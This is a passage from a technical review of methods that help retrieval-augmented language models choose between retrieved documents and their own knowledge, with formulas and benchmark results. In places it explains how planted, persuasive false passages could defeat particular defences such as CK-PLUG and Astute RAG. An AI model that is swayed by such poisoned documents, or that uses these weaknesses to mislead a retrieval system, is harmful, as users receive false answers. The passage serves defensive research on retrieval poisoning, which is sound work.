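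A single adjustable quantity may determine much of a model's preference between retrieved text and its own knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes earlier work that found one direction in a model's internal state that acted as a "knob" for reliance on context. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) measured such a direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B before training copies of the model to follow documents. At least seven of the eight most influential attention heads in the original were also among the top eight in each trained copy they examined.

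They then subtracted the direction from a copy trained with DPO. The share of questions on which it followed the document fell to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% after they subtracted a random direction of the same size. Adding the direction to the original model made it follow documents more, with little effect on its closed-book answers. This kind of training seems mainly to strengthen a tendency the model already has, without erasing the facts it learned. The subtraction also left more answers that matched neither source, so the model did not always return to its own knowledge when it stopped following the document.

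These results make it plausible that training could also shift the preference towards the model's own knowledge, as Knowledgeable-R1 attempts. But Gupta and Gupta trained only towards documents, and *To Copy or Not to Copy* reports that copying is easier to induce than recall. Changing the preference also doesn't help the model tell which source is right. Favouring its own knowledge would help with the page about Sydney, but it would also bring back the wrong answers about Argentina as world champions and ten days of carry-over.

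## Training a model to fall back on its own knowledge

Parametric-knowledge reinforcement trains a model to keep its own correct answer when the retrieved text is wrong. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Knowledgeable-R1. Lin and colleagues give the model a mixture of true and false documents and reward only the true answer, so the model has to learn when to use the documents and when to use its own knowledge. Bi and colleagues, by contrast, had rewarded models for following false documents.

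### Learning from a group of answers

Knowledgeable-R1 builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to train a model for mathematics. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average, whereas older methods needed a second model to estimate how well an answer should score.

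In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

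Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the retrieved page names Sydney. The model writes four answers, one Canberra and three Sydney. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the Canberra answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each Sydney answer has −0.58. Training on these answers moves the model towards Canberra.

But a model that nearly always follows the page may answer Sydney all four times. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025) describes this problem for groups in which every answer is right. It drops those groups, along with groups in which every answer is wrong.

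Lin and colleagues' GRPO baseline sampled 32 answers per question, always with the documents in the prompt. If a model answered from memory 1% of the time when a page contradicted its memory, all 32 answers would follow the page about 72% of the time. Even if the model knows that Australia's capital is Canberra, GRPO can't reward that answer unless it appears in one of the samples.

### Bringing in answers from memory

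Lin and colleagues solve this by also asking the model the question without the documents. Their three "policies" are the same model, with the same parameters, used in three ways.

| Policy | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| PK (parametric knowledge) | Question only | The model writes it from memory |
| CK (contextual knowledge) | Question and documents | The model writes it with the documents in view |
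| RPK (robust parametric knowledge) | Question and documents | The same text that the model wrote under PK |

Under RPK, the training program reuses an answer that the model wrote from the question alone. It places this answer after the prompt that includes the documents and calculates how likely the model would have been to write it there. In the example, the model writes "Canberra" without the page, and the program calculates the probability of that answer with the page about Sydney in the prompt. If the answer is right, training raises that probability, however low it was.

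RPK also rescores the reasoning the model writes before each answer. The model writes this reasoning without seeing the page, so the reasoning can't include an explanation of what is wrong with the page. RPK therefore trains the model to answer as if the page were absent rather than to find the error.

For each question, the model writes 16 answers with the documents and 16 without, and the program rescores the second set. One pass through the training data took 1 hour 38 minutes, compared with 1 hour 19 minutes for GRPO. The trained model answers questions with no extra steps.

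### Comparing memory with the documents

Each policy has its own advantage formula. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they are

$$A_i^{PK} = \frac{R_i^{PK} - \text{mean}(R^{PK})}{\text{std}(R^{PK})}$$

$$A_j^{CK} = \frac{R_j^{CK} - \text{mean}(R^{CK})}{\text{std}(R^{CK})} + \frac{R_j^{CK} - \text{mean}(U)}{\text{std}(U)}$$

$$A_i^{RPK} = \frac{R_i^{RPK} - \text{mean}(U)}{\text{std}(U)}$$

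*U* is the pool of all CK and RPK rewards for the question. An RPK answer has the same reward as the PK answer it came from, because the two have the same text.

The PK formula and the first term of the CK formula are local advantages, which compare an answer only with the model's other answers to the same prompt. The terms containing *U* are global advantages, which compare answers from memory with answers from the documents.

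The global advantage helps when GRPO fails. If four CK answers say Sydney and four memory answers say Canberra, the local CK advantages are all zero. But the rewards pooled across all eight answers have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each Canberra answer has a global advantage of +1 and each Sydney answer has −1. For the holiday question with a genuine handbook page, the signs would be reversed, and the model would learn to follow the page.

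Lin and colleagues include both terms for CK so that the model prefers its documents when both sources are right, since documents are often newer. The formulas give CK answers this extra weight only when some CK answers are right and others are wrong. If every answer from both sources is right, all the advantages are zero.

### Reducing the penalty for wrong memories

When most documents are helpful, answers from memory do worse and mostly receive negative advantages. The model might then learn never to use its memory. Lin and colleagues therefore shrink the negative RPK advantages by a coefficient β:

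$$T(A) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A > 0 \\ \beta A & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They recalculate β for each batch of training questions:

$$\beta = \text{clip}\left(\frac{S_{CK} - S_{RPK+}}{S_{RPK-}},\ 0.01,\ 1\right)$$

$S_{CK}$ is the sum of the CK advantages in the batch, and $S_{RPK+}$ and $S_{RPK-}$ are the sums of the positive and negative RPK advantages. The clip function keeps β between 0.01 and 1. Within those limits, the rule sets β so that the total RPK advantage, after shrinking, equals the total CK advantage.

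This simplifies, because the local CK advantages for a question add up to zero, and so do the global advantages of its CK and RPK answers taken together. $S_{CK}$ must then equal $-(S_{RPK+} + S_{RPK-})$, which gives

$$\beta = \text{clip}\left(\frac{2\,S_{RPK+}}{|S_{RPK-}|} - 1,\ 0.01,\ 1\right)$$

β is therefore 1 when the positive advantages from memory are at least as large in total as the negative ones, and 0.01 when they are about half as large or less. The worse memory does against the documents, the less training penalises its mistakes.

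The full objective adds the three parts:

$$J = \lambda_{PK} J_{PK} + \lambda_{CK} J_{CK} + \lambda_{RPK} J_{RPK}$$

Lin and colleagues set all three weights to 1 in their main tests. The parts have the same form, and the one for RPK is

$$J_{RPK} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \min\left[r_{i,t}\,T(A_i^{RPK}),\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.2)\,T(A_i^{RPK})\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of memory answers, and $r_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives to token *t* of answer *i*, divided by the probability before the update. Both probabilities are computed with the documents in the prompt. The clip removes any benefit from changing a token's probability by more than 20% in the favoured direction in one update.

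The model did not write the memory answers from that prompt, and the ratio $r_{i,t}$ does not correct for this. Training therefore weights an answer that the model would almost never have given with the documents in view as heavily as a common one. With β close to 0.01, RPK is similar to ordinary fine-tuning on the correct memory answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the page is misleading, and the model writes four answers with it and four without it. One of the answers written with the page is right, and three of those written without it are. The eight pooled rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the advantage of each answer.

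| Answers | Each right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the page (CK) | +2.73 | −1.58 |
| From memory, rescored with the page (RPK) | +1 | −1 |
| The same after shrinking, if β is 0.01 | +1 | −0.01 |
| From memory, without the page (PK) | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The +2.73 is a local advantage of 1.73 plus a global advantage of 1. Training makes the right answers more likely when the page is in the prompt, whichever source they came from. Under RPK, it hardly penalises the one wrong answer from memory, but the PK objective does penalise it, so the model still learns not to give that answer when there is no page.

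β depends on the whole batch. This question alone would give a value of 5, which the rule clips to 1, because memory did better than the page. β can be 0.01 here only if the batch also includes plenty of questions on which the documents were right and memory was wrong.

### Training on true and false documents

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main tests use ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues' set of questions with altered passages.

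Bi and colleagues took the facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose popular subjects so that models would probably have learned the facts about them. ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 questions each. Each question in the first part, QA, depends on one fact. Questions in the other two parts depend on a chain of two to four facts. The context changes one fact in the chain in MR (multi-hop reasoning) and all of them in MC (multiple conflicts).

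One MC question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen. The altered text makes Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. Bi and colleagues scored "Željko Komšić" as the faithful answer and "Charles III" as the stubborn one. Lin and colleagues reversed this and counted only "Charles III" as right.

Half of the ConFiQA contexts in training were true and half were false. Lin and colleagues used the passages supplied with the datasets, without a retriever, and did not test injected instructions or jailbreaks.

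### Results with right and wrong documents

The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B's answer exactly matched the reference answer. The fine-tuned baseline was trained on the same mixture of contexts, with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge when the context contradicted it.

| Part and documents | No documents | Plain RAG | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, right | 27.72% | 65.68% | 71.95% | 77.56% | 75.08% |
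| MC, right | 24.66% | 66.39% | 77.70% | 77.36% | 75.51% |
| QA, right | 31.67% | 74.35% | 74.70% | 80.03% | 80.90% |
| MR, wrong | 25.93% | 13.47% | 24.92% | 26.94% | 43.94% |
| MC, wrong | 25.82% | 8.06% | 21.05% | 19.74% | 37.34% |
| QA, wrong | 32.31% | 11.31% | 21.97% | 26.01% | 29.40% |

When the documents were wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 did much better than GRPO on the two multi-hop parts. Astute RAG and CK-PLUG, which need no training, did no better than plain RAG. On the MR questions, adding more misleading passages made little difference, and accuracy was still 40.07% with eight of them.

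The result is much weaker on single-hop questions, which are the ones most like the question about Australia's capital. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 29.40%, only 3.4 points ahead of GRPO and below the 32.31% that the untrained model scored with no documents. An operator who knew that the documents were false would have done better to discard them.

On the multi-hop questions, by contrast, the trained model did better with wrong documents than with none. It answered 43.94% correctly with them and 36.70% of the same questions without them. This may be because ConFiQA only replaces names in accurate descriptions, so the rest of the text can contain clues to the original answer. A page that calls Bobby Moore an American could still mention the England team. An attacker who writes a false passage from scratch wouldn't have to leave such clues.

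Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy does not fall when the context is right. This is true compared with plain RAG, but Knowledgeable-R1 was slightly behind GRPO on two of the three parts. The next table compares the two methods for each model, averaged over the three parts. The last column shows what share of documents would have to be wrong for the gain to outweigh the loss.

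| Model | Change with wrong documents | Change with right documents | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +8.3 points | −5.7 points | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +12.7 points | −1.2 points | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.0 points | −0.8 points | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.2 points | −2.1 points | 21% |

Qwen2.5 7B, the model used in most of the detailed tests, benefited most from the method. The 14-billion-parameter model gained less than a third as much, and it gained more than two points only on MR. These results give little reason to expect that the method would do much for a far larger model.

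The break-even shares are high for a well-kept corpus, but an operator might still accept a small loss on ordinary questions to protect the ones an attacker would target.

Knowledgeable-R1 also had little advantage when the documents contradicted one another. Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.33% with Knowledgeable-R1 and 75.33% with GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.67% with Knowledgeable-R1 and 76.58% with GRPO, although the paper's text swaps these two figures and counts Llama as a second win. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the model would respond to other proportions of wrong passages, such as one in five or four in five. Attacks that plant a single document mostly produce the one-in-five case.

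Irrelevant documents did less harm to plain RAG. On a Chinese pharmacists' licensing exam, plain RAG lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 64.45% to 62.21%, while Knowledgeable-R1 raised it to 67.57% and GRPO to 66.50%. On HotpotQA, which mixes useful passages with distracting ones, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 31.45% and GRPO 27.93%.

### How much of the gain comes from memory

Because a model can fall back only on what it knows, Lin and colleagues also report accuracy on the questions that the untrained model answered correctly without documents. On these questions, with wrong MR contexts, plain RAG scored 32.47%, GRPO 57.61% and Knowledgeable-R1 89.61%. The 22.89% improvement in the paper's abstract is an average over this subset. Across all questions with wrong documents, the average improvement over GRPO was 12.7 points.

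The subset is small, because the untrained model had answered only 25.93% of the MR questions correctly. Getting 89.61% of those right contributes 23.2 points to the overall score of 43.94%. The other 20.7 points come from questions that the model had got wrong before training. For GRPO, the corresponding contributions are 14.9 and 12.0 points. So about half of the 17-point gain over GRPO on MR comes from questions that the model had got wrong before training, rather than from protecting answers that it could already give.

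Training may have taught the model some facts, since the training and test questions come from the same dataset. It raised closed-book accuracy on the MR questions from 25.9% to 36.7%, while GRPO raised it to 31.5%. The model may also have picked up clues from the altered documents, or learned how ConFiQA words its answers.

The test accepts only exact matches, so an incomplete answer counts as wrong. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Parameters vs. Context* that models trained on such conflicts sometimes choose the right answer but stop too early. One wrote "Consor" where the reference answer was "Consort of the United Kingdom". A person would see that the model had resisted the false document, but the test scores the answer the same as if the model had followed it.

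The handbook question belongs to a different group, where the document is right and the model doesn't know the answer. On these questions, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 69.06% on MC and 73.05% on QA, compared with 72.20% and 72.04% for GRPO. At least in this dataset, learning to distrust false documents did not make the model much worse at using true ones when it needed them.

### What each part contributes

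Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B in the two cases where one source is right and the other wrong. (The paper labels its first set of results MR, but the figures are the ones it reports elsewhere for MC.)

| Version | MC, only memory right | MC, only documents right | QA, only memory right | QA, only documents right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
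| Full method | 79.62% | 69.06% | 66.00% | 73.05% |
| Without PK | 75.80% | 69.06% | 66.00% | 72.04% |
| Without PK and RPK (GRPO) | 46.50% | 72.20% | 62.50% | 72.04% |
| Without the local CK advantage | 82.80% | 66.82% | 64.50% | 68.77% |
| Without the global CK advantage | 66.88% | 71.75% | 54.00% | 73.80% |
| Without adaptive β | 52.23% | 72.65% | 53.50% | 74.56% |

Rescoring the memory answers is the most important step on MC. When only memory is right, dropping PK lowers the score by 4 points, and dropping RPK as well lowers it by another 29. Rescoring matters far less on QA, which fits the small gain there. The removals that lower the score most when only memory is right also raise it slightly when only the documents are right, so some of the method's benefit is a general shift towards memory.

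The value of the coefficient β affects performance, but adapting it during training may not matter. On MC, β fell from 0.23 to its floor of 0.01 within eight training steps. Fixing it at 0.01 from the start gave an average of 56.03% over right and wrong contexts, compared with 56.43% for the adaptive rule and 48.05% with β fixed at 1. On QA, however, the adaptive rule had a 2-point advantage over every fixed value.

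In Lin and colleagues' formula, β falls when answers from memory score worse than answers from the documents. That was to be expected here, because half of the documents were true and the model could answer only about a quarter of the MC questions without them. Lin and colleagues take the rapid fall as a sign that training quickly detects that the documents are unreliable, but their formula implies the opposite.

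### How much distrust to train into a model

A developer can adjust how much the model trusts documents by changing the weights of the three objectives. When Lin and colleagues doubled the weight of CK, accuracy on MC was 78.04% with right documents and 32.73% with wrong ones, compared with 77.36% and 19.74% for GRPO. The method beats GRPO in both conditions, so it doesn't just trade accuracy in one for accuracy in the other. This is probably the best evidence for the method, although it comes from one model and one part of ConFiQA.

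The share of wrong contexts in the training data has a larger effect. The table shows results on MR.

| Wrong contexts in training | GRPO, right | Knowledgeable-R1, right | GRPO, wrong | Knowledgeable-R1, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.60% | 72.11% | 14.31% | 17.34% |
| 25% | 74.92% | 73.76% | 20.03% | 29.29% |
| 50% | 77.56% | 75.08% | 26.94% | 43.94% |

Lin and colleagues take the first row as evidence that the model learns to distinguish reliable from unreliable contexts, rather than just learning how often contexts are wrong. But the gain in that row is only 3 points, and the score of 17.34% is well below what the untrained model scored without documents. Most of the protection depends on training with many false contexts.

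A developer can add false contexts to the training data, which can contain a larger share of them than a real corpus does. In this test, raising that share even improved accuracy when the context was correct. But true and false contexts may be harder to tell apart in a real corpus than in ConFiQA. A model trained on data in which half of the contexts are false could then reject a genuine page about a change in the holiday rules.

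Training only on misleading contexts can make a model worse at using helpful ones. In *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B only on misleading contexts and another only on helpful or partly helpful ones. The first scored 47.2% with misleading contexts but 35.8% with helpful ones, below the 42.6% that the untrained model scored on them with plain RAG. The second scored 60.5% with helpful contexts and 11.0% with misleading ones.

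Pham Van and Tran, who argue against fixed rules, built a system that uses an explicit estimate of how reliable the context is to adjust its choice between answers. An operator can change this estimate without retraining. Knowledgeable-R1 can respond to the contents of a page but has no such setting, so if an operator moves it from a curated handbook to the open web, it keeps the balance between context and its own knowledge that it learned in training.

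### Later methods and tests on new questions

Two methods from 2026 build on Knowledgeable-R1, with better reported results. In TRACE, by Huang and colleagues, three models debate each training question. One answers, a stronger one criticises, and the third decides when to end the debate. The researchers then fine-tune the answering model to make the right answers from the debate more likely and the wrong ones less likely. They also penalise it for ending an answer too soon.

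Wang and colleagues' method, RAPS-DA, first trains three copies of the model, each on contexts with a different level of reliability. A fourth copy then writes its own answers and receives token-by-token corrections from whichever of the three suits the question. The operator deploys only the fourth copy. The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | MR, right | MC, right | QA, right | MR, wrong | MC, wrong | QA, wrong |
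|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 43.9% | 37.3% | 29.4% |
| TRACE | 90.9% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 47.6% | 39.0% | 37.5% |
| RAPS-DA | 89.3% | 87.0% | 80.9% | 51.5% | 48.2% | 44.6% |

Part of TRACE's lead comes from finishing its answers. Without the terms that encourage this, it scored 42.6% with wrong MR contexts, slightly below Knowledgeable-R1. TRACE also did worse than Knowledgeable-R1 on HotpotQA with both Qwen and Llama.

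Both papers give the same figures for Knowledgeable-R1 on these tests as the original paper, so neither is an independent replication. But they support the general idea that training can make a model more resistant to false documents without making it worse at using true ones. They also make Knowledgeable-R1's method of rescoring answers from memory seem less essential.

Wang and colleagues also tested Knowledgeable-R1 on two datasets that none of the methods had used in training. On TruthfulQA, without documents, it scored 4.2% and the untrained model 4.4%, both too low to reveal much about either model's knowledge. The other dataset, ConflictQA, pairs factual questions with documents that support or contradict the right answer. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 36.5% on it and GRPO 36.3%, so the large lead that Knowledgeable-R1 had on ConFiQA's multi-hop questions almost disappeared. Plain RAG scored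 34.3%, ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of context 39.7%, and RAPS-DA 42.7%. Wang and colleagues report only one ConflictQA score per method, so Knowledgeable-R1 might still have resisted more false documents than GRPO while making less use of true ones.

This may be because the model learned to recognise how ConFiQA makes its false documents. Attackers can instead write coherent false passages, which are harder for models to resist than swapped names. Lin and colleagues did not test Knowledgeable-R1 against PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG or any other attack designed to persuade a model, so its resistance to deliberate poisoning is still unknown.

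## Weighing memory against documents by prompt, decoding or fine-tuning

Knowledgeable-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose between its memory and retrieved documents. Developers can also bring in the model's own knowledge by writing a prompt, adjusting the probabilities from which the model picks each word, or using simpler fine-tuning. These approaches need different levels of access to the model, and only some let a user see why the model used one source over the other.

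### Writing down what the model remembers

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) has the model write down what it remembers so that it can compare this with the retrieved documents. The model first receives only the question and writes a passage from memory, or states that it lacks the information. It then receives that passage alongside the retrieved ones, each labelled with its source. It groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones. It proposes an answer for each group with a confidence score, and chooses the best-supported answer. This takes one extra call to the model. The method also works with commercial models because it needs only their text output.

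In one example, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage it generated and one retrieved passage named Zachary Levi, while four other retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on 1,042 questions, each with ten web passages found through Google Search. About 70% of the passages did not directly contain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% of the questions correctly without documents, 55.5% with them and 61.7% with Astute RAG. For about a fifth of the questions, only one of the two answers given with and without documents was right. The answer from memory was the right one in 47.4% of these cases, so always trusting either source would have been right only about half the time. Astute RAG gave the right answer in about 80% of them.

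In a harsher test, all five passages for each question were unhelpful. Plain RAG scored more than 50 points below the model without documents, while Astute RAG nearly matched that model. Astute RAG also kept its advantage when retrieval was good.

However, these tests included no planted false passages. The model judges a group partly by how many passages support it and how thorough they are, and an attacker can plant many thorough passages. When Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on ConFiQA's false passages, it scored 9 to 17% with Astute RAG, 16 to 25% with plain RAG and 27 to 43% with no documents.

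The poor results may be partly due to the small model. Wang and colleagues warn that Astute RAG needs a model that follows instructions well, and Llama's score of 1.65% on HotpotQA suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Astute RAG still greatly reduced the harm from wrong contexts in Pham Van and Tran's test.

### Explaining which documents help

*InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) has the model explain which documents are useful before it answers. To create examples, the model receives questions with their retrieved documents and correct answers, and explains how the documents lead to each answer. The developer can put a few of these examples in the prompt, which requires no training, or fine-tune the model on all of them. Either way, the model answers in a single call, but it has to write an explanation as well as the answer.

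The tests used ordinary Wikipedia passages. The retrieved passages lacked the answer for 18 to 59% of questions, depending on the dataset. Without training, InstructRAG scored 2 to 7 points higher than plain RAG on five datasets with Llama 3 8B. The gain was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where plain retrieval had lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 43.4%. InstructRAG raised it to 50.4% without training and to 57.2% with fine-tuning.

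These results show that explanations help a model ignore distracting text, but not that it would reject a convincing lie. The model learns from explanations of how the documents support the right answer, and a planted page about holiday would support "twelve days" just as clearly. In Wang and colleagues' test with only unhelpful passages, an untrained version of InstructRAG still scored far below the model without documents.

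### Changing the probability of each word

CK-PLUG leaves the prompt and the parameters alone and changes the model's choice of tokens as it writes. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who include some of the researchers behind Context-DPO, describe it in *Parameters vs. Context: Fine-Grained Control of Knowledge Reliance in Language Models*. For each token, the program computes the model's probabilities once with the documents in the prompt and once without. It then compares how uncertain the model is in the two cases:

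$$CG = H(p_{mem}) - H(p_{doc})$$

Here $p_{mem}$ holds the probabilities without the documents and $p_{doc}$ those with them. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. A negative *CG*, or confidence gain, means that the documents made the model less sure. CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict and replaces the probability of each leading candidate *x* with

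$$p(x) \propto p_{mem}(x)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{p_{doc}(x)}{p_{mem}(x)}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

The developer sets α between 0 and 1. At 1, the model uses only its memory, and at 0 it favours whatever the documents made more likely.

Suppose a page names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the model has only two candidates for its next word. The model gives Canberra a probability of 80% without the page and 40% with it. Its entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.97 bits, so *CG* is −0.25. Because *CG* is negative, CK-PLUG adjusts the word probabilities.

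| Probabilities | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 80% | 20% |
| With the page | 40% | 60% |
| CK-PLUG, α = 0 | 14% | 86% |
| CK-PLUG, α = 0.5 | 45% | 55% |
| CK-PLUG, automatic α (0.57) | 51% | 49% |
| CK-PLUG, α = 1 | 80% | 20% |

At α = 0.5, $p_{mem}$ cancels out and leaves the square root of $p_{doc}$. This keeps the candidates in the same order, so a model that always picks the likeliest token gives the same answer as it would with $p_{doc}$ alone. The automatic setting calculates α by dividing the entropy with the documents by the sum of the entropies with and without them. CK-PLUG acts only when the entropy is higher with the documents, so this α is always above 0.5 and always shifts the model towards memory.

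CK-PLUG can miss a more persuasive page. If the page raises the probability of Sydney to 95%, the model's entropy falls to 0.29 bits and *CG* becomes positive. CK-PLUG then detects no conflict, and the model answers Sydney at any value of α. Because the method catches pages that confuse the model, it is poorly suited to stopping attackers, who write pages to convince it.

Bi, Liu and colleagues tested four models on three datasets with false contexts. Setting α to 1 raised the share of answers that matched the model's own knowledge by 11 to 29 percentage points. For Llama 3 8B on altered Natural Questions passages, that share rose from 34.1% to 57.6%. They tested the automatic setting on ordinary Wikipedia retrieval instead, where it changed accuracy on four tasks by −1.4 to +6.4 points. The gains with false contexts and the small losses with genuine ones therefore come from different settings.

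Huang and colleagues found that CK-PLUG did no better than plain RAG when the contexts were false. They do not state which value of α they used, and a value near 0.5 would explain the result. CK-PLUG also needs the model's token probabilities and runs the model a second time, without the documents, for each token.

### Letting the prompt set the level of trust

Intent-Guided Decoding (Jin et al., August 2026) also adjusts token probabilities, but the direction depends on what the user asked for. It has a strict mode for users who want the documents' answer and a truth mode for users who want the right answer even if the documents contradict it. An employee asking what the handbook allows would need strict mode, and someone asking about Australia's capital would need truth mode.

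The program compares the model's ordinary prediction with two others. For one, it tells the model to follow the most relevant snippet of the retrieved text. For the other, it averages the model's answers to three differently worded prompts without documents. It combines them as

$$p(x) \propto p_{user}(x)\left(\frac{p_{ctx}(x)}{p_{mem}(x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $p_{user}$ is the ordinary prediction and $p_{ctx}$ is the one that follows the snippet. A positive λ favours the documents and a negative one favours memory. The program recalculates λ for each token. It keeps λ near zero when the two sources agree, then sets its sign from the mode and from how confident each source is. It also weakens the adjustment if the snippet gives poor support or the three closed-book answers disagree.

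With the persuasive page, $p_{user}$ and $p_{ctx}$ might both give Canberra 5%, while $p_{mem}$ gives it 80%. A λ of −0.5 would raise Canberra to 31%, and −1 would restore it to 80%. But the program might not set λ below zero. In truth mode, it favours the documents if their confidence score is more than about 2.3 times that of memory. Over these two words, the scores are 0.71 for the documents and 0.28 for memory, so the program would push slightly further towards Sydney. If the model had given Canberra 95% without the page, the program would have favoured memory.

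An additional check can replace the whole answer with the one from the model's memory, but only if the model strongly favours that answer from memory and does not already favour the document's answer under the ordinary prompt. The check therefore also gives no protection against a document whose answer the model already favours.

Jin and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions. Compared with the same sceptical prompt alone, the method in truth mode raised accuracy by 13.0 to 65.4 points when contexts were misleading and lowered it by 0.6 to 7.2 points when they were genuine. On each model's average results, the gains would outweigh the losses if more than 5 to 15% of contexts were misleading, depending on the model.

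The results on ConflictBank matter most for poisoning because its misleading passages are machine-written evidence for a false claim, rather than genuine text with a name swapped. Qwen2.5 14B scored 12.0% there with the sceptical prompt, 55.4% with Intent-Guided Decoding and 61.2% with no documents. The decoding method recovered most of what the model knew, although no attacker had adapted the passages to defeat it. Llama 3 8B recovered less, scoring 27.6% with the prompt, 46.8% with the decoding method and 55.6% with no documents.

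The three closed-book prompts are important to the method. With only one, Qwen2.5 14B's average accuracy on misleading contexts fell from 73.7% to 54.5%. They also require a lot of computation, since the program needs five sets of probabilities for every token, plus several short draft answers. Jin and colleagues do not report how much delay this adds.

Strict mode makes poisoning worse. On NQ-Swap, Qwen2.5 14B followed the altered passage in 63% of answers without strict mode and 81% with it. The model is following the passage as the user asked, so an operator who uses strict mode for a handbook has to protect the handbook from tampering.

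### Fine-tuning on debates

TRACE, from September 2026, uses its three-model debates only during training, so the finished system answers in one call. Huang and colleagues used Qwen3 32B as the critic and a smaller DeepSeek model as the judge, with at most five rounds per question. The model being trained first answers each question without documents, then answers again during the debate, and its answers may improve or get worse as the debate goes on.

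A program labels each question by whether memory, the documents or both support the right answer. It keeps the right answer and up to two wrong ones from the debate. Leaving out the weights for different kinds of example and the terms that discourage unfinished answers, the loss is

$$L = -\log P(y^+) - \lambda \log\left(1 - P(y^-)\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the right answer, $y^-$ is a wrong one and λ here sets how strongly to suppress it. The program applies this token by token. It discards questions that neither source can answer, so this training does not teach the model to admit that it doesn't know.

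With false ConFiQA contexts, TRACE scored 20 to 34 points higher than plain RAG across two models and the three parts of the dataset. It also scored 13 to 27 points higher with true contexts. But the training and test questions both came from ConFiQA, and ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset also improved both scores in nearly every case. On HotpotQA, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than TRACE with both models.

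The debates contributed little. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with the answers the model gave with and without documents, the average over true and false contexts fell from 65.5% to 62.8%, so a developer could get most of the benefit without running a critic and a judge.

### Giving the model signals about the conflict

Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), the method in *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds three numbers to the model's input. They measure whether the page is on the question's topic, whether it is factually consistent with the question, and whether the model could answer from memory. Two encoders produce the first two numbers. One is trained to place contradictory statements about the same subject close together, and the other to keep them apart. The developer trains 20 artificial tokens and small networks that turn the three numbers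 into input the model can use, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This increases the parameter count by 0.3%, and the model keeps 94% of its speed.

It is unclear what the second number measures, because the encoder was trained on pairs of statements but the formula compares the retrieved text with the question. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" contains no claim that the retrieved text could contradict.

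The results on misleading contexts are also hard to interpret. According to the abstract, such contexts override correct knowledge 29.3 points less often with TCR. The results table marks lower values of this rate as better, but on one dataset it lists Llama 3 8B at 19.5 with plain prompting and 61.9 with TCR. If the label is right, TCR made the model much more likely to be misled. If higher values are actually better, the improvement is 42.4 points, which doesn't match the abstract either. The figures for the other models and dataset don't resolve the discrepancy.

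The results are clearer in tests of ordinary retrieval, which don't involve poisoning. When 30% of the retrieved text was distracting, TCR lost 7.2 points of accuracy and plain prompting lost 18.4. On Natural Questions with a single web page per question, Llama 3 8B scored 54.8% with TCR, 51.2% with Astute RAG and 47.8% with InstructRAG.

Ye and colleagues also found that the model replaced its own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when its score for answering from memory was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when the score was above 0.7. They suggest keeping the model's own answer when the score is above 0.7. This would help against the page about Sydney, but a model with a high score for answering that Argentina holds the World Cup would also keep that answer despite the report of Spain's win.

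### Who can see the decision

The table compares the methods by where the choice between sources takes place and what an operator could show to a user.

| Method | Where the choice takes place | Extra work per answer | Access to the model | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astute RAG | Written comparison of passages | One more call | Text only | Groups, sources and confidence scores |
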